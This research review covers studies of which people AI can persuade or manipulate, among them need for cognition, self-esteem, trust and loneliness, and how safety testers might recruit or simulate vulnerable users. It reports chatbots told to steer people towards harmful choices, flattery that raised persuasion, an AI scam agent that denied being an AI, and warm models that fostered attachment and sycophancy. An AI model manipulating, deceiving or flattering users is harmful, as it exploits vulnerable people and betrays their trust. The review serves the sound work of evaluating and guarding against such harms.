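| Comparison | Share persuaded | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|
| StP-II score one standard deviation higher | | 3.9 |
| AI or another participant as adviser | 83% or 65% | 18 |
| Correct answer held with 50% or 90% confidence | 82% or 60% | 22 |
| Conversation with the AI or a bare hint from it | 42% or 17% | 25 |
| No feedback or feedback about an AI that was always wrong | 48% or 21% | 27 |

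These figures come from different experiments and aren't exactly comparable, but the smallest of the other differences is more than four times the difference for StP-II. The AI's advantage over human advisers didn't depend on hiding that it was an AI. The instructions mentioned only "an advisor", but 94% of the people who talked to the AI correctly guessed that it was an AI.

The figure for confidence can mislead, because unsure people often change their answer even without the AI's influence. Jones and colleagues estimate the chance of this as half of the person's doubt, which is 25% for someone who is 50% confident and 5% for someone who is 90% confident. Subtracting these from the table's 82% and 60% leaves 57 and 55 points, which are almost the same. Confidence therefore helps to predict who will end up believing something false, but it may be of little use for judging how much the AI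 contributed. A control group that answered the questions twice without talking to the AI would show how often people change their answers on their own.

If StP-II scores follow a bell curve, the highest-scoring tenth of a panel averages about 1.75 standard deviations above the mean. Recruiting only this group should therefore raise the share of people the AI persuades by about 6.8 percentage points (1.75 × 3.9), for example from 70% to about 77%. Recruiting only the top fiftieth would raise it to about 79%, assuming that the relationship still holds at such extreme scores.

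A tester needs about 650 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between 70% and 77%. Finding 650 people in the top tenth means screening about 6,500. Testing those people raises the measured persuasion rate by a quarter as much as leaving out the feedback would.

Even the 3.9-point figure may be only a rough estimate. Students filled in the questionnaire after the conversations, when some of them had just learned that the AI had misled them. These students may have been less inclined to say that they enjoy a mental challenge, which would link low need for cognition to persuasion even if the trait had no effect on persuasion. On the other hand, psychology students at one university probably vary less in this trait than the public does, so the questionnaire might separate people better in a wider sample. It would still have to do so several times better to rival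 the effect of feedback.

### Need for cognition points both ways

In *LLMs can persuade only psychologically susceptible humans on societal issues*, Carrillo, Citraro and colleagues (2026) found the opposite for need for cognition. In their Talk2AI project, 770 Italian adults had one conversation a week for four weeks with GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, or a DeepSeek or Mistral model. Each person kept the same model throughout and the same topic, which was climate change, health misinformation or anxiety about mathematics. They began by writing at least 50 words about their position, and the conversation then ran for ten rounds.

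After each conversation, participants rated how strongly they held their original view and how much the conversation had changed their opinion. Most people's conviction changed little. Participants reported more change if they trusted AI more, were more agreeable or extraverted, or had a higher need for cognition.

| | Jones and colleagues | Carrillo and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | American psychology students, about 21 on average | Italian adults aged 18 to 69 |
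| Subject | Puzzles and facts with a correct answer | Contested social issues |
| Contact | Five short conversations in one session | Four conversations over four weeks |
| Measure of change | Answers and confidence before and after | Participants' own estimate |
| When they answered the need for cognition questions | After the conversations | Before each conversation |
| Who changed more | People with a low need for cognition | People with a high need for cognition |

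The most obvious explanation is that participants reported their own change. People who like thinking may be more likely to notice that an argument has affected them, and happier to admit it because they take pride in having an open mind, while people who dislike thinking may adopt the AI's view without noticing. Carrillo and colleagues caution that the self-reports reflect a feeling of having been influenced more than a lasting change of belief. Conviction also barely moved while reported change varied a good deal, so the two measure different things.

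In the first experiment by Jones and colleagues, participants who met an AI that was always wrong rated its reliability at 2.5 out of 7, yet 61% of them followed it on the last question. Self-reports can therefore differ greatly from behaviour, so a trait that predicts what people report about their own minds may not predict how an AI affects them.

The topic may matter too. Petty and Cacioppo's theory predicts that good arguments sway people with a high need for cognition more than they sway others, and that poor arguments sway them less. In the student experiments, the AI often had to defend a falsehood, and participants who made the effort could sometimes find the flaw. On climate change, a model has plenty of accurate material to use. Akbulut and colleagues cite the AISI experiments on more than 700 political issues (Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025), which found that providing many facts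 was one of the main things that made AI persuasive. If AI persuades mainly through facts, the people who pay attention to them may well change their minds the most.

Jones and colleagues could test this with data they have already published. Their analysis accounts for whether the AI was arguing for the truth, but the theory predicts more specifically that low need for cognition should make people more susceptible mainly to false claims. If it increases their susceptibility to true claims just as much, argument quality is probably not the reason for the conflict.

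The last possible explanation is *attrition*, the loss of participants during the study. The Italian panel company invited 2,545 people, and 814 finished all four weeks. The researchers kept 770 of them, or 30% of those invited. The four sessions involved a lot of reading and writing, so people who enjoy thinking were probably more likely to complete them. That alone would not reverse the result, because if attrition only reduced the number of people with a low need for cognition, those who remained would still change their views as much as others like them.

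Attrition could reverse the result if it also depended on how people responded to the AI. Suppose a study invites 1,000 people with a low need for cognition and 1,000 with a high one, and the AI can sway 50% of the first group but only 40% of the second. In the low group, the people it sways feel overwhelmed and tend to quit, so 15% of them finish, compared with 25% of the rest. In the high group, the people it sways find the conversations exciting, so 45% of them finish, compared with 35% of the rest.

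The study would then end with 590 people, or 29.5% of those invited. Of these, 75 of the 200 people with a low need for cognition (38%) would have changed their minds, compared with 180 of the 390 with a high need (46%). The researchers would conclude that people who like thinking are easier to sway, when the opposite is true. These numbers are invented, and this explanation is less likely than the other two because attrition would have to work in opposite directions in the two groups. Comparing the first-week answers of people who dropped out with those of people who stayed would help to check it.

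An experiment could decide between these explanations by measuring need for cognition before the conversation, randomly assigning the AI to argue for true or false claims on both puzzles and social issues, and recording both how much participants changed their minds and how much they thought they had. Until someone runs it, testers who recruit only people with a low need for cognition, or only people with a high one, are guessing which group is more susceptible.

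The Italian study's data can't show that AI has no effect on people who aren't susceptible, although its title suggests this. The study had no control group without an AI, and it doesn't divide people into those AI can persuade and those it can't. It does offer a clue about how stable susceptibility is. The measured traits, together with features of the conversations, explained 17% of the variation in reported opinion change. Adding a constant for each participant, which captures whether that person generally reported more or less change than others, raised this to 55%.

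Some people reported more change than others week after week, and their questionnaire answers mostly didn't account for the difference. They may be more susceptible in some way that nobody has yet measured, or they may tend to choose higher ratings on the sliders. If they are more susceptible, an initial conversation could be a better screening test than any personality scale. A tester could have everyone talk to an AI about a harmless topic, measure how much each person's answers change, and invite those whose answers changed most to the main trial. Some people's answers would have changed by chance, so they would need to talk to the AI about several topics before the tester could trust the result.

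### Harmful advice, trust and self-esteem

Participants in the Italian study mostly discussed ideas, so changing their minds might have benefited them. Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, instead had an AI give deliberately bad advice. In each scenario, 233 participants rated one good option and three harmful ones, talked to a version of GPT-4o for at least ten turns, and then rated the options again. Someone shopping for a fitness tracker could choose a sensible one, a suspiciously cheap one with almost no reviews, one that was over budget, or one with a costly subscription. Other participants considered emotional problems such as criticism at work, where the harmful options were to withdraw, vent without solving anything, or blame oneself.

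A neutral version of the AI tried to help. Two manipulative versions earned points for steering people towards a harmful option, and one of them also had a list of established psychological strategies. In the emotional scenarios, people shifted to a harmful option in about 42% of cases with either manipulative version and in 13% with the neutral one. In the financial scenarios, they did so in about 60% of cases with the manipulative versions. For the neutral version, the paper reports 28% in its results and 36% in its abstract, both well below 60%.

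Sabour and colleagues measured participants' traits before the conversations. In the financial scenarios, people with lower self-esteem were more likely to shift towards a harmful option. Unemployed people and people with more trust in AI were also more likely to shift, but these links were significant only at the lenient 10% level. In the emotional scenarios, people who felt more strongly bound by social norms such as reciprocity did better. People who formed emotional commitments easily did somewhat worse, but this link was also significant only at the 10% level.

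Several of these findings could be due to chance. The survey covered at least 13 characteristics, including five personality traits, self-esteem, social support and marital status. If the researchers tested all 13 in both kinds of scenario, they should expect two or three links at the 10% level even if no trait made any difference. To show that a trait makes people susceptible, they would also need to show that the manipulative AI, compared with the neutral one, worsens the choices of people with that trait more than it worsens other people's. If people with low self-esteem choose badly after talking to either AI, the manipulation may not be what sets them apart. The study had only 233 people, split across two subjects and three versions of the AI, which is too few to estimate such differences well.

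The result for self-esteem fits Janis's early studies better than Rhodes and Wood's meta-analysis, but a linear analysis can't detect the mid-range peak that Rhodes and Wood found. The researchers also excluded people who reported a mental or physical health condition or were having treatment for one. This was a reasonable precaution, but it probably removed some of the people with the lowest self-esteem and many of those a safety tester would most want to know about.

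Participants also played assigned roles, such as someone with a given budget or a quarrel with a friend, rather than making decisions about their own lives. A person with a secure job can imagine harsh criticism from a manager without feeling the fear that might make bad advice tempting. The scenarios may therefore understate how much personal circumstances matter.

Trust in AI is the only trait that both the study by Sabour and colleagues and the Italian study linked to more influence. That makes it a better trait to recruit by than need for cognition, though the evidence is thin. The link was weak in the study by Sabour and colleagues. In the Italian study, people who said they trusted AI also said it had changed their minds, but both answers could come from a general enthusiasm for the technology. Trust can also change. In the experiments by Jones and colleagues, people relied heavily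 on the AI from the first conversation, and their reliance fell when feedback exposed its mistakes. A tester should therefore measure trust just before the conversation rather than rely on a panel's year-old records.

Giving the AI a list of psychological strategies made little difference to how many people shifted towards harmful options. In Google DeepMind's policy studies, instructions to manipulate raised the share of replies with manipulative cues from 8.8% to 30.3%, but also did not significantly increase the number of people who changed their views. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less change, perhaps because the model used them on people who were already resisting. Jones and colleagues found that flattery and misleading statements were associated with successful persuasion. When the AI's first message flattered the participant, the odds of persuasion were about 2.5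 times as high. However, they didn't assign these tactics at random, so flattery may partly be a sign that the conversation was already going well.

In *The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues, 2026), 1,035 people in the UK and the US chose a practical question, such as whether to start investing, and discussed it with GPT-4o. Some conversations had a hidden aim, either beneficial or harmful, such as promoting high-risk investments. Participants rated a related statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. Scores from four published methods for detecting manipulation or judging persuasive quality did not correlate with how far participants' beliefs moved.

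This is useful evidence against judging a model by its words alone, but the measure may exaggerate the problem. Shen and colleagues counted the size of each change and ignored its direction. If a crude scare tactic pushes one person 10 points towards the AI's position and another 10 points away from it, both count as a change of 10. The same change is recorded if a participant moves the slider 10 points because he forgot where he first put it. A tactic could therefore be quite effective at moving people in the intended direction and still show little connection with this measure.

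### Whether it helps a model to know the person

If traits affect how people respond to an argument, a model given someone's traits should be able to choose more persuasive arguments for that person. This is called *personalised persuasion*. If an AI can do it well, a trial that uses a generic pitch might greatly understate the danger to a lonely or gullible user.

Published results differ on how much personalising messages increases their persuasiveness. Akbulut and colleagues cite Matz and colleagues (2024), who found that AI-written messages matched to a person's psychological profile were significantly more persuasive than unmatched ones. They contrast this with the AISI experiments, in which personalisation had only small effects. Carrillo and colleagues report that Simchon and colleagues (2024) found a modest but reliable advantage for tailored messages in an experiment. Shen and colleagues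 describe the results of Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) as mixed, since the generic messages were already persuasive.

In an experiment by Salvi and colleagues (2025), 820 people took part in debates. Carrillo and colleagues report that GPT-4, when given basic demographic facts about its opponent, had 81.7% higher odds of changing that person's opinion than a human debater did. If the humans had changed 30% of minds, GPT-4 would have changed about 44%. But this comparison combines the effect of debating an AI with the effect of giving the AI demographic facts. Isolating the second effect requires comparing the same AI with and without those facts.

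The studies also define "personalisation" differently. A message can match someone's personality, mention their job, appeal to their political values or respond to a worry they have just expressed. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that these differences explain some of the disagreement between studies. The topics vary too. Matz and colleagues included advertisements for consumer products, where a playful or serious tone may determine whether the message persuades, while a person's view of a tax policy may depend more on the quality of the argument.

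Conversation may also make a profile less necessary, because a chatbot can ask people what they care about, while someone writing a leaflet has to guess. Once a customer has said she wants to retire early and is afraid of inflation, her extraversion score probably adds little. A profile should then help more with single messages than with long conversations. The existing studies only partly fit this prediction, since Hackenburg and Margetts found mixed results with short messages.

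Small effects and limited samples alone could produce much of the disagreement. Suppose one pitch moves introverts by 5 points and extraverts by 3, another does the reverse, and each group makes up half the population. Giving everybody the same pitch would move them by 4 points on average. A model that always picked the right pitch would move them by 5. If the model relied on a short questionnaire that put 70% of people in the right group, it would move them by 0.7 × 5 + 0.3 × 3 = 4.4 points on average, only 0.4 more than using the same pitch for everybody.

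Personalisation therefore adds 0.4 points in this example, even though each pitch works much better on one group than on the other. If answers have a standard deviation of 20 points, a trial would need about 78,000 participants to have an 80% chance of detecting the gain. That is slightly more than all three AISI experiments combined. A study with a thousand participants would usually miss the gain, and would greatly overestimate it when it did detect it.

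Testers face the same difficulty when they recruit by personality. A profile helps a persuader only as far as it predicts how the person will respond, and the best questionnaire result from the student experiments was 3.9 percentage points per standard deviation. Even a capable model could predict little about a person's response from such scores.

The experiment by Sabour and colleagues can't measure the value of a profile, because every version of the AI, including the neutral one, received the participant's personality scores. Shen and colleagues used a more suitable design with six conditions. They separately varied whether the AI had a profile of the participant and whether it had a harmful hidden aim, a beneficial one or none. This design can test whether a profile adds more when the AI is trying to do harm. Their paper's main findings are about detecting and predicting belief change,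 but the dataset is public.

A small average gain from personalisation doesn't rule out a large gain for a few people. In the example above, 2% of users might have a fear or an unmet need that makes one pitch irresistible, but this would barely change the average across all users. Knowing a person's situation may also help a persuader more than knowing their personality. In the customer-service experiment by Jiang and colleagues, one sentence about being short of money changed the way many of the models argued, although nobody measured whether it made them more persuasive.

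Testers should therefore give the model the kind of information it will have in use. A ten-question personality test is a poor substitute for an assistant's memory of six months of conversations, in which a user may have mentioned his savings, his divorce and a friend he has lost touch with. The personalisation experiments described here gave the AI demographic facts, survey answers or personality scores, so they can't show what it could do with such a memory.

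## Loneliness and attachment: trials lasting weeks and records of real use

An assistant can build a memory of someone's savings, divorce and lost friends only if that person keeps talking to it for months. Loneliness may be one reason people do. So loneliness could matter a great deal over half a year even if it doesn't change how someone responds in a ten-minute chat.

Loneliness could make people easier for a chatbot to influence through attachment, disclosure or time, even if they are no easier to persuade with an argument. A user who would be sad to lose a chatbot may follow its suggestions to keep the relationship pleasant. A user who confides in it gives it information it can use to tailor its pitches, and earlier interviews described in *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions* (2025) suggest that users of Replika, a companion chatbot, confide partly because they see it as non-judgemental.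 A user who chats every evening hears more pitches and may see less of the friends who would warn him against them. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) also proposes that people who want company more will see a chatbot as more human, which will increase its effect on their relationships with other people.

People who worry about lonely users may be concerned about exposure (lonely people use AI more), harm (AI harms them more) or susceptibility (AI can influence them more easily). Evidence for one of these claims can be poor evidence for another.

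### What a loneliness score measures

The usual measure of loneliness is the UCLA Loneliness Scale. Its short version has eight items about experiences such as lacking companionship or feeling left out, and people answer how often each applies to them. No item covers whether they live alone, so a student in a crowded flat may score higher than a widower who lives by himself and sings in a choir. Researchers measure contact with other people separately, for example by asking how many relatives and friends someone sees or could call on for help.

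Loneliness scores also overlap with low mood. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) describes AISI's month-long trial, in which participants completed the eight-item loneliness scale and answered questions on social contact, depression, anxiety and wellbeing. Some of the loneliness items grouped with the questions on mood rather than those on social contact. A tester who recruits lonely people will therefore probably recruit more depressed people too, and should measure both loneliness and depression.

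Without a control group, a trial can make a chatbot seem to help lonely people when it harms them. Suppose lonely participants' scores on a loneliness scale from 1 to 4 fall from 3.2 to 3.1 during a month with a chatbot, while other participants stay at 1.8. The chatbot seems to have helped the lonely participants slightly. But if lonely people in a control group without a chatbot fall from 3.2 to 2.9, and the others stay at 1.8, then the chatbot left lonely people 0.2 points lonelier than they would have been and had no effect on the others.

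### Who turns to chatbots for company

The most direct evidence that lonely people use AI more comes from a study that followed more than 2,000 adults for 12 months. Lonelier people turned to social chatbots more, and heavier use also predicted more loneliness, according to *do ai companions make loneliness worse?* (Moen, 2026), an article on the website of the app veisund.

Following people over time helps to show whether loneliness or chatbot use came first, but something else could still cause both. A man whose marriage is failing might start talking to a chatbot in March and feel loneliest in June, when his wife moves out, and the chatbot would seem to have made him lonelier. The two findings together suggest a vicious circle, but it may be a weak one. If a one-standard-deviation increase in loneliness raised use by 0.1 standard deviations, and a one-standard-deviation increase in use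 raised loneliness by 0.1, one cycle would add only 0.01 standard deviations to the original increase in loneliness.

Using AI for company is common in Britain. A third of the 2,028 adults in the AISI trial had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the past year, mostly through general assistants such as ChatGPT. Kirk and colleagues included emotional and social health in their analysis of what predicted this use, but the two predictors they highlight are being young and using AI heavily in general. So a trial that recruits lonely people from an online panel won't necessarily get people who already use AI for company.

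Asking people why they use a chatbot won't reliably identify them either. *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025), by Yutong Zhang and colleagues, surveyed 1,131 American users of Character.AI, a platform for chatting with invented characters. *Nature Human Behaviour* published the research in August 2026. Fewer than 12% named companionship as their main motive, but over half described the chatbot in words such as "friend" or "partner", according to *你会和AI掏心掏肺吗？* (Liu, 2026), a Chinese newspaper report on the published paper. More than 80% of the chat histories participants shared included attempts to get emotional or social support.

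### Whether chatbots make people lonelier

Talking with a chatbot can make people feel less lonely for a while. In a week-long experiment from *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024), by De Freitas and colleagues, participants felt less lonely after each daily session than before it, and less lonely than the control group on most days. But loneliness also fell over the week in the control group, so some of the week's decline probably came from taking part in a study.

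The relief didn't last in a two-week trial at the University of British Columbia with nearly 300 first-semester students, described in SmarterArticles' *No Better Than a Notebook* (2026). The researchers had some students text a randomly chosen fellow student, others chat daily with a supportive AI companion, and the rest write one sentence a day in a journal. Only those who texted a person became less lonely. The AI companion did no better or worse than the journal, so two weeks of daily use don't seem to have harmed the students on average.

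The largest trial of this kind to measure loneliness and dependence in people using ChatGPT is a collaboration between OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked 981 adults to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to personal topics (such as what they were most grateful for), impersonal topics or topics of their choice. Average loneliness fell slightly over the month, but everyone used the chatbot, so the trial can't show whether ChatGPT was the reason. Fang and colleagues mention holidays and the change of season as other possible explanations.

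People who spent more time with ChatGPT each day were lonelier, more emotionally dependent on it and less sociable at the end of the month, even after adjusting for their starting scores. The coefficient for loneliness was 0.03. If that is the change per minute of daily use, someone who chatted for 15 minutes a day would end up 0.3 points lonelier, on a scale from 1 to 4, than someone who chatted for five. That would be a sizeable gap, since participants' starting scores had a standard deviation of 0.77. But participants chose how long to chat, and feeling lonely may well have led some of them to chat for longer.

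Loneliness at the start strongly predicted loneliness at the end, with a coefficient of 0.88, so two people who began one point apart ended about 0.88 points apart on average. This mainly shows that lonely people tend to stay lonely. It isn't evidence that chatbots harm lonely people more than others. Some people score high at first partly because they answer on a bad day, and their next score will usually be lower whatever they do in between, a possibility Fang and colleagues acknowledge. The slight narrowing of the gap therefore isn't evidence that ChatGPT helped the loneliest participants.

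The trial contains some evidence on who was affected more. Fang and colleagues report that personal conversations reduced socialising among people who already socialised little, but the coefficient is negative, which would normally mean that the people who socialised most lost more. This needs clarification before anyone uses it to choose participants. In exploratory analyses, people who attached strongly to others, or avoided their own emotions, were lonelier at the end than their starting scores predicted. The trial had no group that didn't use AI, so these people might have become lonelier anyway. Older participants and those who had used companion chatbots before were more dependent on ChatGPT at the end.

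More recently, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, addressed the lack of a control group by randomly assigning 625 active ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either 14 days or one day. Compared with the one-day group, the 14-day group became less lonely, saw more people in person and spent more time socialising. The difference in loneliness was small (a coefficient of −0.10), but it persisted two weeks after they resumed using AI.

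About 84% of these people said they used ChatGPT most often for productivity rather than company, and some said they asked other people for help with tasks they would normally have given to AI. An assistant can therefore increase loneliness without becoming a companion, by giving people fewer reasons to talk to colleagues. Participants knew they had given up AI, so they may have made a special effort to see friends. But the experiment makes it harder to attribute the link between AI use and loneliness solely to lonely people using AI more.

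These are all average effects. The best evidence that AI companionship might be worse for isolated people comes from Zhang and colleagues' survey. Liu writes that users who talked to Character.AI often and found it meaningful generally reported higher wellbeing, but that among people with few close friends and relatives, frequent use was associated with lower wellbeing. People who confided more also tended to have lower wellbeing. SmarterArticles' *Social Junk Food* (2026) reports that Zhang called AI companionship a "social snack" because it offers short-term relief without what people need for long-term emotional health.

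The survey measured people's wellbeing and the size of their social circles, but not whether a chatbot changed either. Among people with few friends, those going through a hard time have more reason to use Character.AI, and more to confide, than those who are content, which alone could produce the pattern. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed Character.AI users twice and found that sustained companion use predicted less contact with people, which in turn predicted lower wellbeing. This fits Zhao and colleagues' results, but nobody assigned these users to keep or give up their companions. A deactivation experiment that recruited enough people with very small social circles could show whether AI does more harm to them than to other people.

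### Models that seek a relationship

Fang and colleagues varied the chatbot's voice and topics, while AISI's researchers varied how much the AI behaved like a friend. They used a *steering vector*, a set of numbers added to the internal activity of Meta's model Llama-3.1-70B to make it warmer or colder. The warmest of the five versions joked, claimed to have feelings and experiences, and showed interest in the user as a person, while the coldest was formal and avoided all of that. A written instruction would have been simpler, but a participant could undo it by asking the model to talk like a close friend.

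The 2,028 participants were representative of British adults in age, gender and race. They talked to their version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers randomly assigned them to discuss either their emotional and personal lives or British policy, and gave half of the models a memory of earlier conversations. The table shows how people with the two warm versions differed from people with the two cold ones. Asterisks mark statistically significant differences.

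| Outcome | Warm versions compared with cold ones |
|---|---|
| Found the AI engaging | 7.4 points higher* |
| Found the AI helpful | 0.2 points higher |
| Sad that the week's conversations were over | 6.0 points higher* |
| Felt understood | 10.3 points higher* |
| Relied on the AI | 2.7 points higher* |
| Saw the AI as more of a friend than a tool | 14.5 points higher* |
| Expected to seek AI companionship in future | 5.8 points higher* |
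| Emotional health | No difference |
| Social health, including loneliness | 0.04 standard deviations better |

On scales from 0 to 100, the warm versions' advantage in engagement shrank from 11 points in the first session to 4 in the twentieth, while sadness about the end of the week's conversations grew. Kirk and colleagues describe this as wanting the AI more while liking it less, a pattern that also occurs in addiction.

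At the end of the month, the researchers told participants that the servers would shut down and let them either say goodbye to their AI or finish immediately. Pay was fixed, so a farewell cost them time. About 44% said goodbye. In a parallel study whose participants talked to the AI in only one session, the odds were half as high, which works out at about 28%. Many people are evidently polite to a machine they have just met, so only some of the farewells reflect a month of contact. People also weren't randomly assigned to the one-session study, and the warm versions didn't get significantly more goodbyes than the cold ones overall. The highest rate was for a moderately warm version. <br>

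After saying goodbye to the coldest version, 15.8% of people felt more negative towards it, compared with 2% to 3.5% for the other versions, so testers need to plan the ending of such a trial carefully.

Kirk and colleagues also looked for people who came to want the AI more while liking it less, and found that 23% of participants did. Combining a warm model with emotional conversations, rather than a cold model with political ones, raised the share from roughly 18% to 27%. The classification depends only on whether each person's ratings tended to rise or fall, so a slight drift counts as much as a large one. *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI* (Dolan, 2026) reports on a review of 12 studies that found meaningful bonds with chatbots and robots but no convincing evidence of true attachment or a distinct addiction.

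The results matter for developers because a moderately warm version produced the most attachment, and Kirk and colleagues estimate that the typical model released in 2025 was already fairly close to that level of warmth. However, the steering vector also made the model more sycophantic, so some of the attachment may have been a response to flattery.

The published results don't show whether lonely people became more attached or were worse off. The average effect on emotional health has a margin of error of about 0.05 standard deviations. If lonely people's answers vary as much as everyone else's, the trial would have an 80% chance of detecting a gap of about 0.24 standard deviations between the effect on the loneliest tenth and the effect on the rest. That is four times the average difference in emotional health between people assigned emotional conversations and those assigned political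 ones, which was 0.06 standard deviations. A trial with 2,000 people could therefore miss a serious problem among the loneliest 200.

### What records of real conversations can show

Companies can study far more people by analysing their users' existing conversations. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), an Anthropic study, used automated methods to examine 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. It looked for *disempowerment*, which includes cases where an AI could distort a user's view of reality, and for factors that might make this worse, such as signs that the user was vulnerable.

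About one conversation in 300 showed signs of severe vulnerability. The study estimates that a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have 300,000 of these, and about 76,000 with severe potential to distort users' view of reality. Conversations with signs of vulnerability and other aggravating factors were more likely to show disempowerment. Software development made up about 40% of use but carried little risk, so a tester who sampled conversations at random would spend much of the budget on coding conversations.

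These figures are counts of conversations, and they can't easily be converted into counts of people. Suppose 1,000 users have 30 conversations each, and 100 of the 30,000 conversations show severe vulnerability. Those 100 could come from 100 users who each had one bad day, or from five users who were each in crisis in 20 conversations. A trial would need a very different recruitment plan in each case.

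The link between vulnerability and disempowerment also needs careful interpretation, because both judgements come from the same text. If a frightened man writes that his neighbours are spying on him and the chatbot agrees, his message is a sign of vulnerability and the reply distorts his picture of reality. A calm person with the same belief might get the same reply without counting as vulnerable. Severe vulnerability is also different from loneliness. A very lonely person may ask only for recipes, and a classifier can't detect loneliness from that text.

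Researchers can get round this by linking conversations to questionnaires. In the 2025 version of their study, Zhang and colleagues collected 464,687 messages from 237 of the people they surveyed, an average of nearly 2,000 each. They used a statistical correction because people who share their chats may differ from those who don't. A similar study that measured loneliness months before the conversations could show how lonely people use AI and how it responds to them, but not what they would have done without AI.

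### Whether lonely people are easier to steer

There is very little evidence on whether AI influences lonelier people more, although AISI's trial collected much of the data needed to find out. Participants answered the loneliness questions before they first talked to the AI. Each week they discussed moral dilemmas with it and whether to give part of a £5 bonus to charity. In the political conversations, the AI argued for a policy. Researchers could therefore check whether lonelier participants were influenced more, and whether a warm model made the difference larger. Kirk and colleagues have left the results on influence for a separate paper.

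If lonely people talk to AI more, they may be influenced more overall, even if each message affects them no more than it affects other people. In the eight-week trial of covert political persuasion, the effect was larger among people who had used the platform most. AISI reports that AI systems can outperform human experts at changing people's views in short text conversations, so AI can be persuasive without a lonely user or a long relationship.

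Romance-baiting scammers consider loneliness when they choose targets. They befriend or court a stranger online for weeks, then steer that person into a fake investment. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with 145 people who had worked in or around such operations, many of them victims of human trafficking. The scammers look for people with money who also seem lonely, eager for connection, responsive and not very sceptical. They drop anyone who seldom replies or keeps raising doubts.

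This evidence is weaker than it seems, because scammers who drop sceptical or sociable people early never learn how many of them would have paid in the end. Scammers also choose people by starting a conversation and seeing how they respond, not by using a loneliness scale. A tester could screen participants in much the same way.

Gressel and colleagues then simulated the friendship stage of the scam. For a week, 22 volunteers texted with two partners whom they believed to be human. One was a trained university staff member. The other was an AI agent, built mainly on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, that made typing errors, delayed its replies and denied being an AI. Both kept the relationship platonic. On the seventh day, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app. Ten of the 22 installed it for the AI and four for the human. The volunteers also trusted the AI more.

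The two partners recommended different apps, one for productivity and one for puzzles, so part of the gap may reflect which app people wanted. Screening for severe distress also removed some of the people scammers would target. The trial measured trust and connection but didn't report compliance by loneliness, and with only 22 volunteers such a breakdown would have been of little use. Suppose half had been lonely, and seven of those 11 had complied with the AI, compared with three of the other 11. If loneliness made no difference, a gap at least that large would arise by chance about one time in five.

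A larger trial could combine the two designs by giving people a warm or a cold model for several weeks, then having the model make a harmless request. Suppose 20% of both lonely people and others agree to the cold model's request, while 50% of lonely people and 35% of others agree to the warm model's. Detecting that warmth has a larger effect on lonely people would take about 280 people in each of the four groups, or 1,120 in total, just over half as many as AISI recruited. If "lonely" means the loneliest tenth of a panel, the tester would have to screen about 5,600 people to find 560 who qualify, though the eight questions take only a minute or two to answer.

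## Tests that use simulated vulnerable users

Researchers might have to screen 5,600 people to find 560 lonely ones for a trial. With simulated users, a tester can write a description of a lonely person in a minute and have a language model play that person a thousand times, and no one is harmed if the chatbot being tested behaves badly. Simulated users also make it easy to look for harms that affect few users, such as the 2% whom the therapy chatbot of Williams and colleagues learned to mislead.

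### Two retired teachers

A tester who wants to know whether an investment chatbot treats lonely customers differently could start by writing two personas. Both men are retired teachers aged 71 with £200,000 in a pension pot, little knowledge of investing and a sister who visits on Sundays. One is content with the company he has, while the other often feels left out. The sister is in both personas so that the men differ in loneliness but not in how many visitors they have.

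Next, a language model plays each teacher. The tester might instruct it to write short messages and mention personal facts only when they come up. Each teacher asks the chatbot where to put his savings, and the conversation runs for ten turns. A judge, usually another language model, reads each transcript and records whether the chatbot used false urgency, fear or other manipulative tactics. Finally, the tester compares the scores for the two personas.

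If the judge finds such tactics in 12 of 100 conversations with the contented teacher and 24 of 100 with the lonely one, the gap is 12 percentage points with a standard error of 5.4, so chance is an unlikely explanation. More conversations would make the estimate of the gap more precise, but only for these two teachers. Another tester might describe loneliness differently, or choose a retired nurse instead of a teacher, and get a different gap.

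Suppose the gap varies from one pair of personas to the next with a standard deviation of 15 points. If a tester runs 2,000 conversations with a single pair, the result will typically be off from the average gap across all pairs by about 15 points. If the tester splits the same 2,000 conversations across 50 pairs, with 20 per persona, the typical error is 2.7 points. Testers should therefore write many pairs of personas instead of running one pair many times.

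Testers also have to decide how freely the simulated users may talk. If the users improvise, a lonely teacher may ask whether the chatbot enjoys his company, which the contented one never does, so the two conversations differ. A fixed script avoids this difference. *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions* (2026) gave fifteen models the same 30 messages from a user who gradually develops psychosis. But a scripted user can't react, so if the chatbot asks whom he could call for help, his next message ignores the question. A tester can use both methods, first letting the teachers improvise and then repeating the test with messages that are identical except for one sentence about feeling lonely.

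*Vulnerability-Amplifying Interaction Loops* (Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues, 2026) reports a large test of the improvised kind. The test combined five psychiatric vulnerabilities with six things a user might want from a chatbot, such as permission to do something risky or an exclusive relationship. One of the vulnerabilities was insecure attachment, a fear of abandonment that leads people to keep asking for reassurance. Each of the 30 resulting personas had three conversations with each of nine chatbots, for a total of 810. Claude Sonnet 4.5 played the users, and a judge scored the chatbots' behaviour from 1 to 10 on 13 risks to mental health.

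On average, the chatbots behaved worst towards personas with psychosis or mania and best towards those with obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD), with insecure attachment and depression in between. Their behaviour also depended on what the user wanted. Personas with OCD usually got fairly safe replies, but got more worrying ones when they sought an exclusive relationship or help with a risky plan. Someone testing for loneliness should therefore also vary the user's aim, because a chatbot may treat a lonely man who wants a recipe very differently from one who wants a girlfriend.

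The chatbots' behaviour also tended to get worse as conversations went on, so a test of single replies would miss much of the decline. The decline began earlier and was sharper when users sought dependence or wanted the chatbot to glorify their condition.

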